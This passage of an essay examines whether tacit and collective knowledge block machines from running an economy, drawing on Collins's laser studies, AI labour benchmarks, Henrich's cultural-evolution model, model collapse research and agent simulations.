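Somatic knowledge may be no obstacle to a machine. A computer can calculate the curve in far less than a millisecond, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. Somebody only has to notice and record relational knowledge. Collins thought collective knowledge was the real difficulty. Keith Taber explains in a review of the book that Collins located this knowledge in society itself, compared society's connected brains to the neurons of a single brain, and described individuals as parasites that feed on the knowledge. Collins used collective knowledge to explain why people can do things that depend on interpreting a social situation, while animals and machines cannot.

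Language models pose a problem for this view. They have never lived in a community, yet they can usually tell a joke from an insult, which they learned to do from text. Communities produced that text, so Collins may be right that this knowledge comes from communities and still have underestimated how much of it a machine can learn from their writing.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

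Collins based much of his thinking on the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which produces its beam by sending an electrical discharge across a gas at roughly atmospheric pressure. Defence researchers in Quebec invented it in the late 1960s and published brief details in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examined how other laboratories learned to make one.

Collins later reported, in *Changing Order* (1985), that no scientist had succeeded in building the laser by using only written sources, even though some papers were detailed. In a passage quoted by the website Commoncog, he says that some gave the cross-section of the electrodes, instructions for machining them and even the manufacturers' part numbers. Scientists also failed if they had learned from a middleman who had never built the laser. Some failed even after talking freely with someone who had.

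In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a visitor could learn. The laser needs a capacitor, a large, heavy component that stores electric charge. The circuit diagram doesn't show how long the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode should be, so anyone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it opposes sudden changes in current, and too much inductance stops the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode.

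In Collins's later terms, this knowledge was relational. Now that he has explained it in print, any language model may have learned it. He also studied a similar case, the measurement of sapphire crystals. Physicists measure a crystal's quality by making it vibrate and timing how long the vibrations take to die away, and they need a support that absorbs almost no energy. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that western laboratories took until 1999 to match measurements that a group at Moscow State University had made about twenty years earlier. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge, but he also suggests that results would be easier to repeat if experimenters reported a little more.

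In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to examine what happens when people with unwritten know-how leave. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists had initially underestimated the design work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

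MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Documents would survive, but anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of what the earlier designers knew. They wrote three years after the United States stopped nuclear tests, when the number of designers with first-hand experience of testing could only fall. Their conclusion is a forecast that nobody has tested.

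Still, the laser also shows that reinvention is possible. Its inventors in Quebec had no working model to visit, so they found out what worked by experiment. Contact with them spared other laboratories from repeating those experiments. A machine with no practitioner to learn from would therefore need more time and materials and would fail more often, but it might still succeed. The extra failures would matter most when rebuilding from little, because a small settlement could not absorb many of them.

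### Vinding's oil rig and Sotala's sensors

Vinding applies the idea to the whole economy. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he writes that most of what people do at work "is not written down anywhere". His examples include turning the right knobs on an oil rig and reading other people's faces. Even when people have written a lot about a subject, they have left out much more. This know-how is partly in workers' brains and muscles and partly in how organisations function as a whole. Nobody can deduce most of it from a few principles, so people learn it by trial and error. Vinding concludes that, to expand the economy, any system has to work with this know-how. In practice, that would mean working with the people who have it, perhaps for a long time.

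Sotala replied in 2017 that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, and that a machine can learn a pattern from data without anybody putting it into words. Computers were already better than people at recognising faces and were beginning to match them at reading emotions. A DeepMind system improved power-use efficiency by 15 percent at Google's data centres, where engineers had already worked hard to save power. Sotala cited a rule of thumb that a machine needs about ten million labelled examples to match human performance, but he expected firms to collect them because the savings were so large. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said the company might ask Google to install more sensors where its system lacked information.

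He also expected firms to redesign work so that they would no longer need the old know-how. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns each item a location, in an order that makes little sense to people, and directs workers to it, so they don't have to know where things are kept.

The claim about pattern recognition has held up well. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples, so Sotala's figure of ten million was too pessimistic for many kinds of work. His industrial examples have held up less consistently. Uber, which he expected to replace its drivers, sold its self-driving division in 2020, although Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Foxconn, which he described as fully automating its factories, still relies on very large numbers of assembly workers. At Amazon, software took over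 keeping track of where items were, while people continued to pick them up, which meant handling objects as different as a teapot and a sock.

Sotala allowed several decades for all this, so slow progress in factories does not prove him wrong. But his best example was a data centre, which is full of computers and easy to fit with sensors. The reply depends on how cheaply a firm can record the skill it wants to copy, which varies greatly from job to job.

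### Work that leaves a record

Customer support by text chat leaves an almost complete record, including every word between the worker and the customer and whether the problem was solved. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied a software company that gave its support staff an assistant based on a language model. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which staff could ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and marked the ones handled by the most successful workers.

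The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. Among 5,172 workers, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, in both speed and quality. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as workers without it did after more than six months. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

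The less skilled workers also began to write more like the best ones. When software failures shut the assistant down, people who had used it for some time still did better than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned from it. This is what Sotala predicted. The model found the pattern in how the best workers calmed angry customers from their chats, so nobody had to ask them to explain it, which they might not have been able to do. The result also supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claim that AI can turn local knowledge into data. But people still handled every conversation, and the assistant passed on methods that people had already worked out.

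Creative and technical freelancers deliver files, so a model can learn from millions of finished drawings and videos, but it has much less data on how people made them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges compare the two results. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

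Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the work with a detailed checklist for each project. This often failed, especially in design, because work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. In a small example of tacit knowledge, the judges agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time about which work was acceptable, though nobody had managed to write down what made it acceptable.

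At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a rate of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. In October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the ranking published by Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, with 21.25 percent, or 51 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 20.83 percent.

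Better models account for only part of that rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a spending limit of $30 per project for the first agents. By the time of Fable 5, the limit was $150 for that model and $50 for others. Agents had up to 24 hours and more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. An employer could provide all of this too, so the later figures are a fairer guide to what agents can do.

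The failures look like those of a novice. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but a close look showed crude, rounded prongs that no professional would deliver. For a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was shapeless. Longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

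Models are also poor at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, while human judges had put it at 6.25 percent. The Center attributes the gap largely to the automated judge's difficulty operating professional software, so poor taste may not be the main reason.

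A score of 100 percent on the benchmark would still leave much know-how untested. The organisers left out projects that involve physical labour or talking to clients, and each brief had to contain enough information to finish the job. A freelancer who works out what an indecisive client wants uses knowledge that the benchmark excludes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues for similar reasons that high scores would not imply the full automation of digital professions.

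### Work that leaves none

Laboratory work depends on manual skill and trained observation, but most of it leaves only a short written method and a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, one group could use the internet and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. No one taught either group how to do the tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

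Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey hands-on skills better than text. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they would have been useful.

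Collins would have expected these low success rates from people who learn without contact with practitioners. But the trial had no third group with an experienced teacher, so it can't show how much contact would have helped. More than half of the people without language models succeeded at a task that usually requires direct instruction from a mentor. That was far more than the researchers had expected, and it counts against Collins. Video may be able to convey some of the knowledge that once required a visit. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and a person's failure to follow their advice doesn't show that a machine could not do the work itself.

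Robots face the second obstacle. There is no archive of hand movements comparable to the written internet, so robotics companies have to create one, often by paying people to steer robots through tasks by remote control. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a system trained on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework in about a hundred homes, together with data from other kinds of robot and pictures and text from the web. The company's engineers then sent robots into homes that were not in the training data and told them to clean a kitchen or a bedroom.

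The robots could put dishes in a sink and wipe up spills in rooms they had never been in. After training in about a hundred places, they did roughly as well as robots that had practised in the test rooms. This suggests that a robot doesn't need separate training for every workplace, which matters for Vinding's argument. But unfamiliar drawer handles, which people rarely need to be taught to use, still caused trouble, and some robots repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer.

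Robots can also learn by trial and error, which Vinding regarded as the only way to acquire most know-how. In *π\*0.6*, also from 2025, Physical Intelligence let robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes while people stepped in to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work the robots did in a given time and roughly halved their failures. Robots have probably improved since, and every copy can benefit from one robot's practice, as with language models.

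A robot can drop a shirt a hundred times at almost no cost, but mistakes on an oil rig are expensive and dangerous, and rare emergencies give few chances to practise. Simulation can provide more practice if somebody understands the emergency well enough to simulate it. A furnace lining might crack once in several years, and each crack may be different, so recording how a foreman repairs them could take most of his career. If the company replaces him sooner, its machines will have to learn the remaining repairs on a working furnace.

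## Knowledge that accumulates over generations

The foreman may have improved on the furnace repair he was taught, and he can teach the better method to an apprentice. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture: knowledge grows over generations because each generation learns from the last and adds to what it learned. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but they seem to add very little. No single person worked out how to smelt copper or build an ocean-going canoe. Machines running an economy independently would at least have to keep this knowledge from shrinking, and they would have to add to it to keep up with a society that keeps improving.

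The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a society as a "collective brain". In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that a group's inventiveness depends less on its cleverest members than on how many people share ideas and how well they learn from one another. In a large, well-connected group, more people stumble on improvements, and more can combine them. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Bakshi draws partly on this idea to argue that even a single generally intelligent machine would depend on something collective, including a way of passing knowledge on.

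### How a population gains or loses a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show how a group could lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent. Suppose *N* people differ in how well they make nets, and every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners do worse than the best net-maker because they see the finished net and some of the maker's movements but have to guess the rest. A few do better, through luck or experiment.

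The model represents the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The most common result lies α below the best net-maker's skill, so α measures the loss in copying. The other number, β, measures how widely the results spread. The average of a Gumbel distribution is always 0.577β above its most common value, so

new average = best − α + 0.577β.

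The previous generation learned in the same way, so its skills have the same spread. The best of *N* people then stands, on average, β·ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm:

best = old average + β·ln *N*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Copying errors pull the average down by α in each generation. Larger populations pull it up, because their best member is further above the average and everyone copies that person. The skill grows only if the population is larger than

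*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

If α is six times β, *N*\* is about 230. A population of 1,000 would improve by about 1.5β each generation, while a population of 100 would lose about 0.8β. If learners' results varied half as much, α would be twelve times β, and *N*\* would rise to about 91,000. A fairly small change in how people learn can therefore require a population 400 times as large.

The ratio α/β is higher for skills that are harder to copy. The highest ratio that a population can sustain is 0.577 + ln *N*, which is 7.5 for a thousand people and 14.4 for a million. By this measure, a population a thousand times larger can sustain skills only about twice as hard. The model also explains how a population can get better at simple skills while it loses difficult ones. *N* counts only people who can learn from one another, so a million people in isolated villages of a hundred could sustain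 only the skills that a hundred people could.

A small group can also lose a skill through bad luck. If only three people can build a canoe, one storm may drown them all. *Model 9*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Henrich's model, notes that small populations are more likely to lose traits by chance. *Chapter 13 Demography*, part of a textbook on cultural change, adds that some innovations may be so difficult that they need many people thinking about them.

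### Tasmania, Pacific islands and a computer game

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. As Henrich recounts, Tasmanians were making only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

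At least some of this difference came from loss. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing. Europeans found Tasmanians wearing loose wallaby skins, while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Over the same period, Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly, which fits the model if stone tools were easier to copy.

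Fishing is a more doubtful case. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. But the archaeologist Bassett argues that the older bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear after the fish bones disappear. He adds that his argument does not depend on Tasmanians having once fished, since it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool coast full of fish had never learned to catch them.

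In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect across ten island societies. They counted the kinds of tool each society used for fishing and gathering shellfish around early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. But ten societies is a very small sample, and the pattern has large exceptions. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19.

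An experiment can rule out differences in climate and history. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own and learned from other members' attempts. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. This shows that group size can have the predicted effect, though a game among students is very different from ten thousand years of life on an island.

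### Is population size the cause?

Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that models like Henrich's link population to culture only under implausible conditions. One of these is that learners copy the best person available, when people in small societies often learn from their parents. If every child copied a parent and nobody sought out an expert, the term with ln *N* would disappear:

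change in average skill = −α + 0.577β.

With α six times β, skill would fall by 5.4β in each generation, whether the population was a hundred or a million. But this cannot be a complete explanation either, because every difficult skill would then decay everywhere. People must either learn from someone better than average at some point or make up the loss through their own practice. Learning from a parent first and from an expert later would restore some effect of population size.

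Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the models' predictions conflict with the evidence. Studies of hunter-gatherers had found no clear link between population and the number or complexity of tools, and the risk of running out of food seemed to explain the differences better. Kline and Boyd had already objected that such studies used mainland groups and had no data on contact with neighbours, from whom even a small group can learn. Henrich, Boyd, Derex, Kline and others replied that Vaesen and colleagues had ignored research linking population size to innovation and to the complexity of languages.

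Given the experiment and the islands, population size probably affects what a group can remember and invent. It is much less clear that population size caused the losses in Tasmania, which is a single case with no comparison group. The people there may also have had less use for some tools as the climate changed. For machines, who learns from whom matters more than the history of Tasmania, because developers can choose it.

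### A summary of culture, or a participant in it

A language model takes in the written part of the collective brain during training. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that such models are best understood as a new way for people to learn from one another, rather than as independent minds. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Like a price, a language model sums up a great deal of information while leaving out most of the details.

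Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, has stressed the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering it. In 2023 she and two colleagues described an experiment in which people and language models had to choose something to draw a circle with when there was no compass. A ruler is closely associated with a compass but doesn't help, while a teapot has a round bottom that can be traced. Young children usually picked the teapot, and some of the models did much worse. Models have improved so much since then that the result provides little evidence about current systems. A better test would be whether a model can discover something that nobody has written about.

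Harry Halpin makes a related criticism in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence* (2025). He argues that AI research adopted a picture of intelligence as the property of a self-contained individual, which he traces to the philosophers John Locke and Immanuel Kant. That picture obscures the fact that language models depend on knowledge that millions of people put on the web. Halpin wants computers to help groups of people think together rather than imitate one person thinking alone.

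Machines could still replace people's work even if, as these writers rightly say, the models' knowledge came from people. Printing was a cultural technology, and it put scribes out of business. Their argument matters more to whether machines could operate without people. If models only pass on what people have written, knowledge will stop growing when people stop writing. Some public writing has already declined. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Programmers may have learned just as much from the chatbot, but their conversations with it were not public.

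Genewein and colleagues think that machines can add to the record as well as inherit it. A model may write a program, a proof or a scientific paper that saves other models from doing the same work. Those models can read the result when they need it, or developers can include it in the next generation's training data. Copies of one model can also combine the adjustments that each would make to its internal numbers. Because machines can share what they learn much faster than people can, Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually develop much faster too.

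In Henrich's terms, copying a file brings α down to zero. A small settlement of machines would not lose a technique merely because it was small, as long as it had the technique on file and could replace worn-out storage devices. This is a large advantage when rebuilding from little. Learning from another machine's experience can be harder. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of another agent's actions may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions, because it may leave out the reasons for those actions. The hands-on skills discussed in the previous section may also transfer badly between robots with different bodies.

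Perfect copying doesn't produce anything new, and Alexander Lerchner has suggested that systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein, Lerchner and their colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. If so, machines might have to discover new concepts from their own observations and experiments.

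The thought experiment sets a very hard test. No human of 1600 could have reached general relativity alone either. The theory took three centuries of work by many people with improving instruments. A fairer comparison would give a large population of such models telescopes, laboratories and many rounds of learning from one another. Genewein and colleagues accept that a collective of models might go well beyond human level even if each member could not.

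### Agents that leave notes for one another

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether agents would build on one another's work in *TerraLingua* (2026). They put twenty language-model agents in a simulated grid of 2,500 squares with scarce food. The agents could move, talk, share or steal energy, and have offspring. Each lived for at most 100 time steps and could carry only a short memory from one step to the next. But they could leave written notes that others could find, edit and pass on, even after the writer had died.

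Agents used the notes to record where food was, divide up territory and propose rules. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to a procedure for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. The longest chains of notes, in which each note drew on an earlier one, averaged 175 links in the standard version of the world. When food was plentiful and agents had a longer memory, a larger share of their notes was highly original, but the longest chains averaged 102 links.

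Telling agents to be creative made them write more notes but neglect eating. They wrote 9.6 notes each, compared with 5.3 in the standard version, but their populations died out after about 108 steps on average, compared with 1,671. Giving agents a memory of the last twenty steps also made populations die out sooner. The researchers conclude that knowledge accumulates only when a population survives, its members can read what others have left, and they have some reason to create without neglecting everything else.

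In another version, agents could write notes but not read them. Chains of notes stayed short because agents could not build on notes they could not see. Populations without readable notes survived for 2,251 steps on average, about a third longer than those with them. The researchers suggest this was because agents had less to think about. There is no sign that accumulated notes helped agents survive in the way that a better net or a warmer cloak would have helped Tasmanians.

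The notes could not have helped in quite the same way, because agents could not turn them into tools that changed their world. *TerraLingua* is evidence that agents can build on a shared body of writing, but not that they can accumulate productive knowledge. Language models judged how original each note was and which earlier notes it drew on. Every run started with twenty agents, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger population would have accumulated more.

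### Learning from machine-written text

Machines that extended the record would also have to learn from what earlier machines had written. This may become necessary fairly soon, because Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated a risk of this kind of training in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, trained a second on text from the first, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

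Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one document in a thousand describes an unusual furnace repair, and that the next model learns from 1,000 documents written by the last. The chance that none of them mentions the repair is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent.

Once one generation has missed a rare fact, later generations have nowhere to learn it from. Small populations can lose skills by chance in the same way. Real training sets are vastly larger, but they also contain facts far rarer than one in a thousand.

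The outcome changes if developers keep the old material. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two policies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model where each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so after a hundred it was a hundred times as large as after one. When each generation added its data to everything that came before, the newest errors made up a smaller and smaller share of the total. The error after *n* generations then grew only as

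1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. Experiments with small language models also showed performance getting worse under replacement but not under accumulation. Libraries protect human knowledge in much the same way, since a student can go back to the original book when a teacher has misunderstood it.

Keeping the old material prevents decline, but improvement requires a way to pick out the better results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also played chess, did this by itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than it would have chosen without searching. The next version learned to choose such moves immediately, so its own search started from better initial choices. Henrich's learners improve in a similar way, by copying the best of many attempts. AlphaZero could rely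 on the rules of chess to determine who had won, but there is no simple rule for judging whether one history of France is better than another. Genewein and colleagues name the lack of fast and reliable ways to judge general ability as one of the most plausible obstacles to machines that improve themselves.

### Many copies, few differences

Choosing the best of many attempts helps only if the attempts differ. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students. Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, were associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. They also predicted how pairs of features would combine, and wrote a theory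 to explain each answer. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the patterns in the data, and 0 meant no better than random guessing.

| Task | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

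On the fourth task, which used pairs of features for gender, both people and models did little better than chance. On each of the other three, the average model matched or beat the average person, but people gained more from pooling their predictions because their errors differed more, so more of them cancelled out. On single features, people's pooled predictions beat the models' pooled predictions even when the groups were the same size, though the lead was statistically significant only for race.

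The written theories showed the same contrast. Judges who did not know who wrote each theory preferred the models' theories. But the human theories were on average 2.2 times as far apart as the models', by a measure of difference in meaning. A clustering program always put at least 92 percent of the models' theories in clusters, and never more than 32 percent of the human ones. The 25 language models were all different, so theories from copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike.

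After seeing the correct patterns, the models rewrote their theories more than people did. However, people made larger changes when their predictions had been worse, while Li and colleagues found no such link among the models. This difference may matter for accumulating knowledge, which depends on keeping what works and changing what does not. The study covers a single topic in social science, and most of its human participants were still students, so the results could differ in engineering.

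Henrich's formula can illustrate what similarity might cost. Nobody has measured α or β for machines, and a difference in the meaning of two theories is not the same as a difference in their quality, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose first that neither people nor machines lose anything in copying, and that machines' results have a spread 2.3 times smaller than people's. The number of copies, *M*, that would improve as fast as *N* people then satisfies

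0.577 + ln *M* = 2.3 × (0.577 + ln *N*).

It would take about 84,000 copies to keep up with 100 people, and about 17 million to keep up with 1,000.

Now suppose that people lose something in copying, with α six times their β as in the earlier example, while the machines still lose nothing. A thousand people then improve by 1.5β per generation, and about 17 copies would be enough to match them. A human generation also takes decades, while a round of learning among machines might take hours. In this example, accurate copying matters far more than variety. It would matter less for simple skills, which people already copy well.

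The formula also assumes that the *N* attempts are independent. If a million copies make only a thousand different attempts, they improve about half as much in each round as a million independent learners would. Adding another million copies would hardly help unless they tried something different. Developers could increase the variety by using different models, training data or instructions, or by letting groups work separately for a while before they compare results. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, human groups whose members were only partly connected produced more complex solutions than groups in which everyone saw everything at once. *TerraLingua* cites a similar finding for groups of language models. Sharing every result immediately may therefore be a mistake, even when it takes no effort.

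### 722 mathematical manuscripts

The largest single test of whether machines can add to human knowledge is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In September, the company had claimed to have used the same model to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry.

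Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the statement in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is new and worth having. They also have to check the reasoning in the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which OpenAI has warned could contain errors. Independent experts have had very little time to do any of this, so we don't yet know how many of the 722 manuscripts contain real discoveries.

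If even a few dozen of the results prove correct and new, it will be hard to maintain that language models only summarise what people have written. Farrell and his co-authors could fairly answer that people invented the concepts, posed many of the problems, and built Lean and its library of earlier proofs. New theorems about existing concepts would also leave Lerchner's question open, because he doubts that models can form new concepts at all.

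To tell whether the model's knowledge accumulates, we can check whether its later proofs use theorems it proved earlier, and whether mathematicians or other models also use those theorems. Lean makes this unusually easy because every proof has to include references to the earlier results it uses, and few other fields have a similar record.

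## Firms, markets and institutions run by machines

The proof checker Lean lets a mathematician use a theorem without trusting whoever proved it, but most buyers have no such check on what they buy. A smelter that pays in advance for a furnace lining depends on the supplier to use the right brick, deliver the lining and replace it if it fails. Companies, contracts and courts reduce the risk enough for strangers to make such deals. An economy run by machines would need the same institutions or something that serves the same purpose.

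### What firms and rules add to production

*The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the British economist Ronald Coase, argues that firms exist because using a market has costs. Somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for every exchange. Without these costs, everyone could work alone and buy each service when they needed it. Inside a firm, one employment contract replaces many separate ones, since the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But managing people has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it through the market.

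Suppose a part costs $100 to make, whoever makes it. Buying it adds $8 for finding a supplier and agreeing on terms, while making it in-house adds $12 for supervision, so the firm buys. If software cuts supervision to $3, the firm will make the part itself. But if software also cuts the added cost of buying to $1, the firm will keep buying. Coase noted that most inventions change both costs, and that firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more.

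The economic historian Douglass North studied the rules that firms and traders work under. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. Villagers can trade without a court because they will meet again, but strangers may not. Suppose an honest deal earns each side $10, while cheating earns $30 once and ends the relationship. If *p* is the chance that each deal leads to another, honesty earns on average

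10 + 10*p* + 10*p*² + … = 10/(1 − *p*).

Honesty pays better only if *p* is above two-thirds, which is unlikely for a merchant selling to a stranger at a distant fair. Paul Milgrom, North and Barry Weingast argued in 1990 that private judges at medieval fairs solved this problem by keeping records of who had cheated. Traders could consult a judge before dealing with a stranger, so *p* became the chance that a merchant would want to trade again with anyone. If that chance is 95 percent, honesty is worth $200.

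Institutions of this kind are expensive. North and John Wallis estimated that arranging, checking and enforcing exchanges took up more than 45 percent of American national income in 1970, up from about 25 percent in 1870. Clerks, accountants, lawyers and supervisors do much of this work, and machines could take over a good deal of it without replacing the institutions themselves.

Organisations can also have aims of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgements may differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a smelter only if the ore will last and the copper price will hold. One director believes both, one believes only the first, and one believes only the second. Each condition has a majority, so if the board votes on the conditions separately, the company will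 build the smelter even though two of the three directors think it should not.

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as existing superintelligences, much as *The other superintelligence* does. In a talk described in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he concluded that AI systems separated from people become dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they are not part of production. His example was Kaizen, a Japanese method of improving production in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps. Kaizen is good evidence that managers should listen to the people on the line, but weaker evidence that the improvements have to come from people, since a factory could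 also give that information to machines.

### Which problems copies would share

Employers pay bonuses and hire supervisors partly because workers have interests of their own and can hide how hard they are working. Machines have no living expenses and no reason to stop work early, so a single owner who gives every copy of a machine the same goal may save much of the cost of supervision.

Conflicts return when copies work for different owners. An agent buying copper for a cable company and an agent selling it for a mine have opposing instructions, even if both run on the same model. Each has a reason to conceal the worst price it would accept. Weyl stresses common knowledge, which consists of facts that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. Copies start with a lot of it because they share the same training, but they don't automatically know what the others have seen since.

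Enforcement may be harder among copies than among people. The judges' records at a medieval fair worked only if a cheat could not easily return under another name. Software can change its name easily, so a useful record would have to identify the agent's owner. A fine also has no effect on an agent without money, unless the owner pays it.

### The fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He gives a 25 percent chance that real automated firms will roughly match his description.

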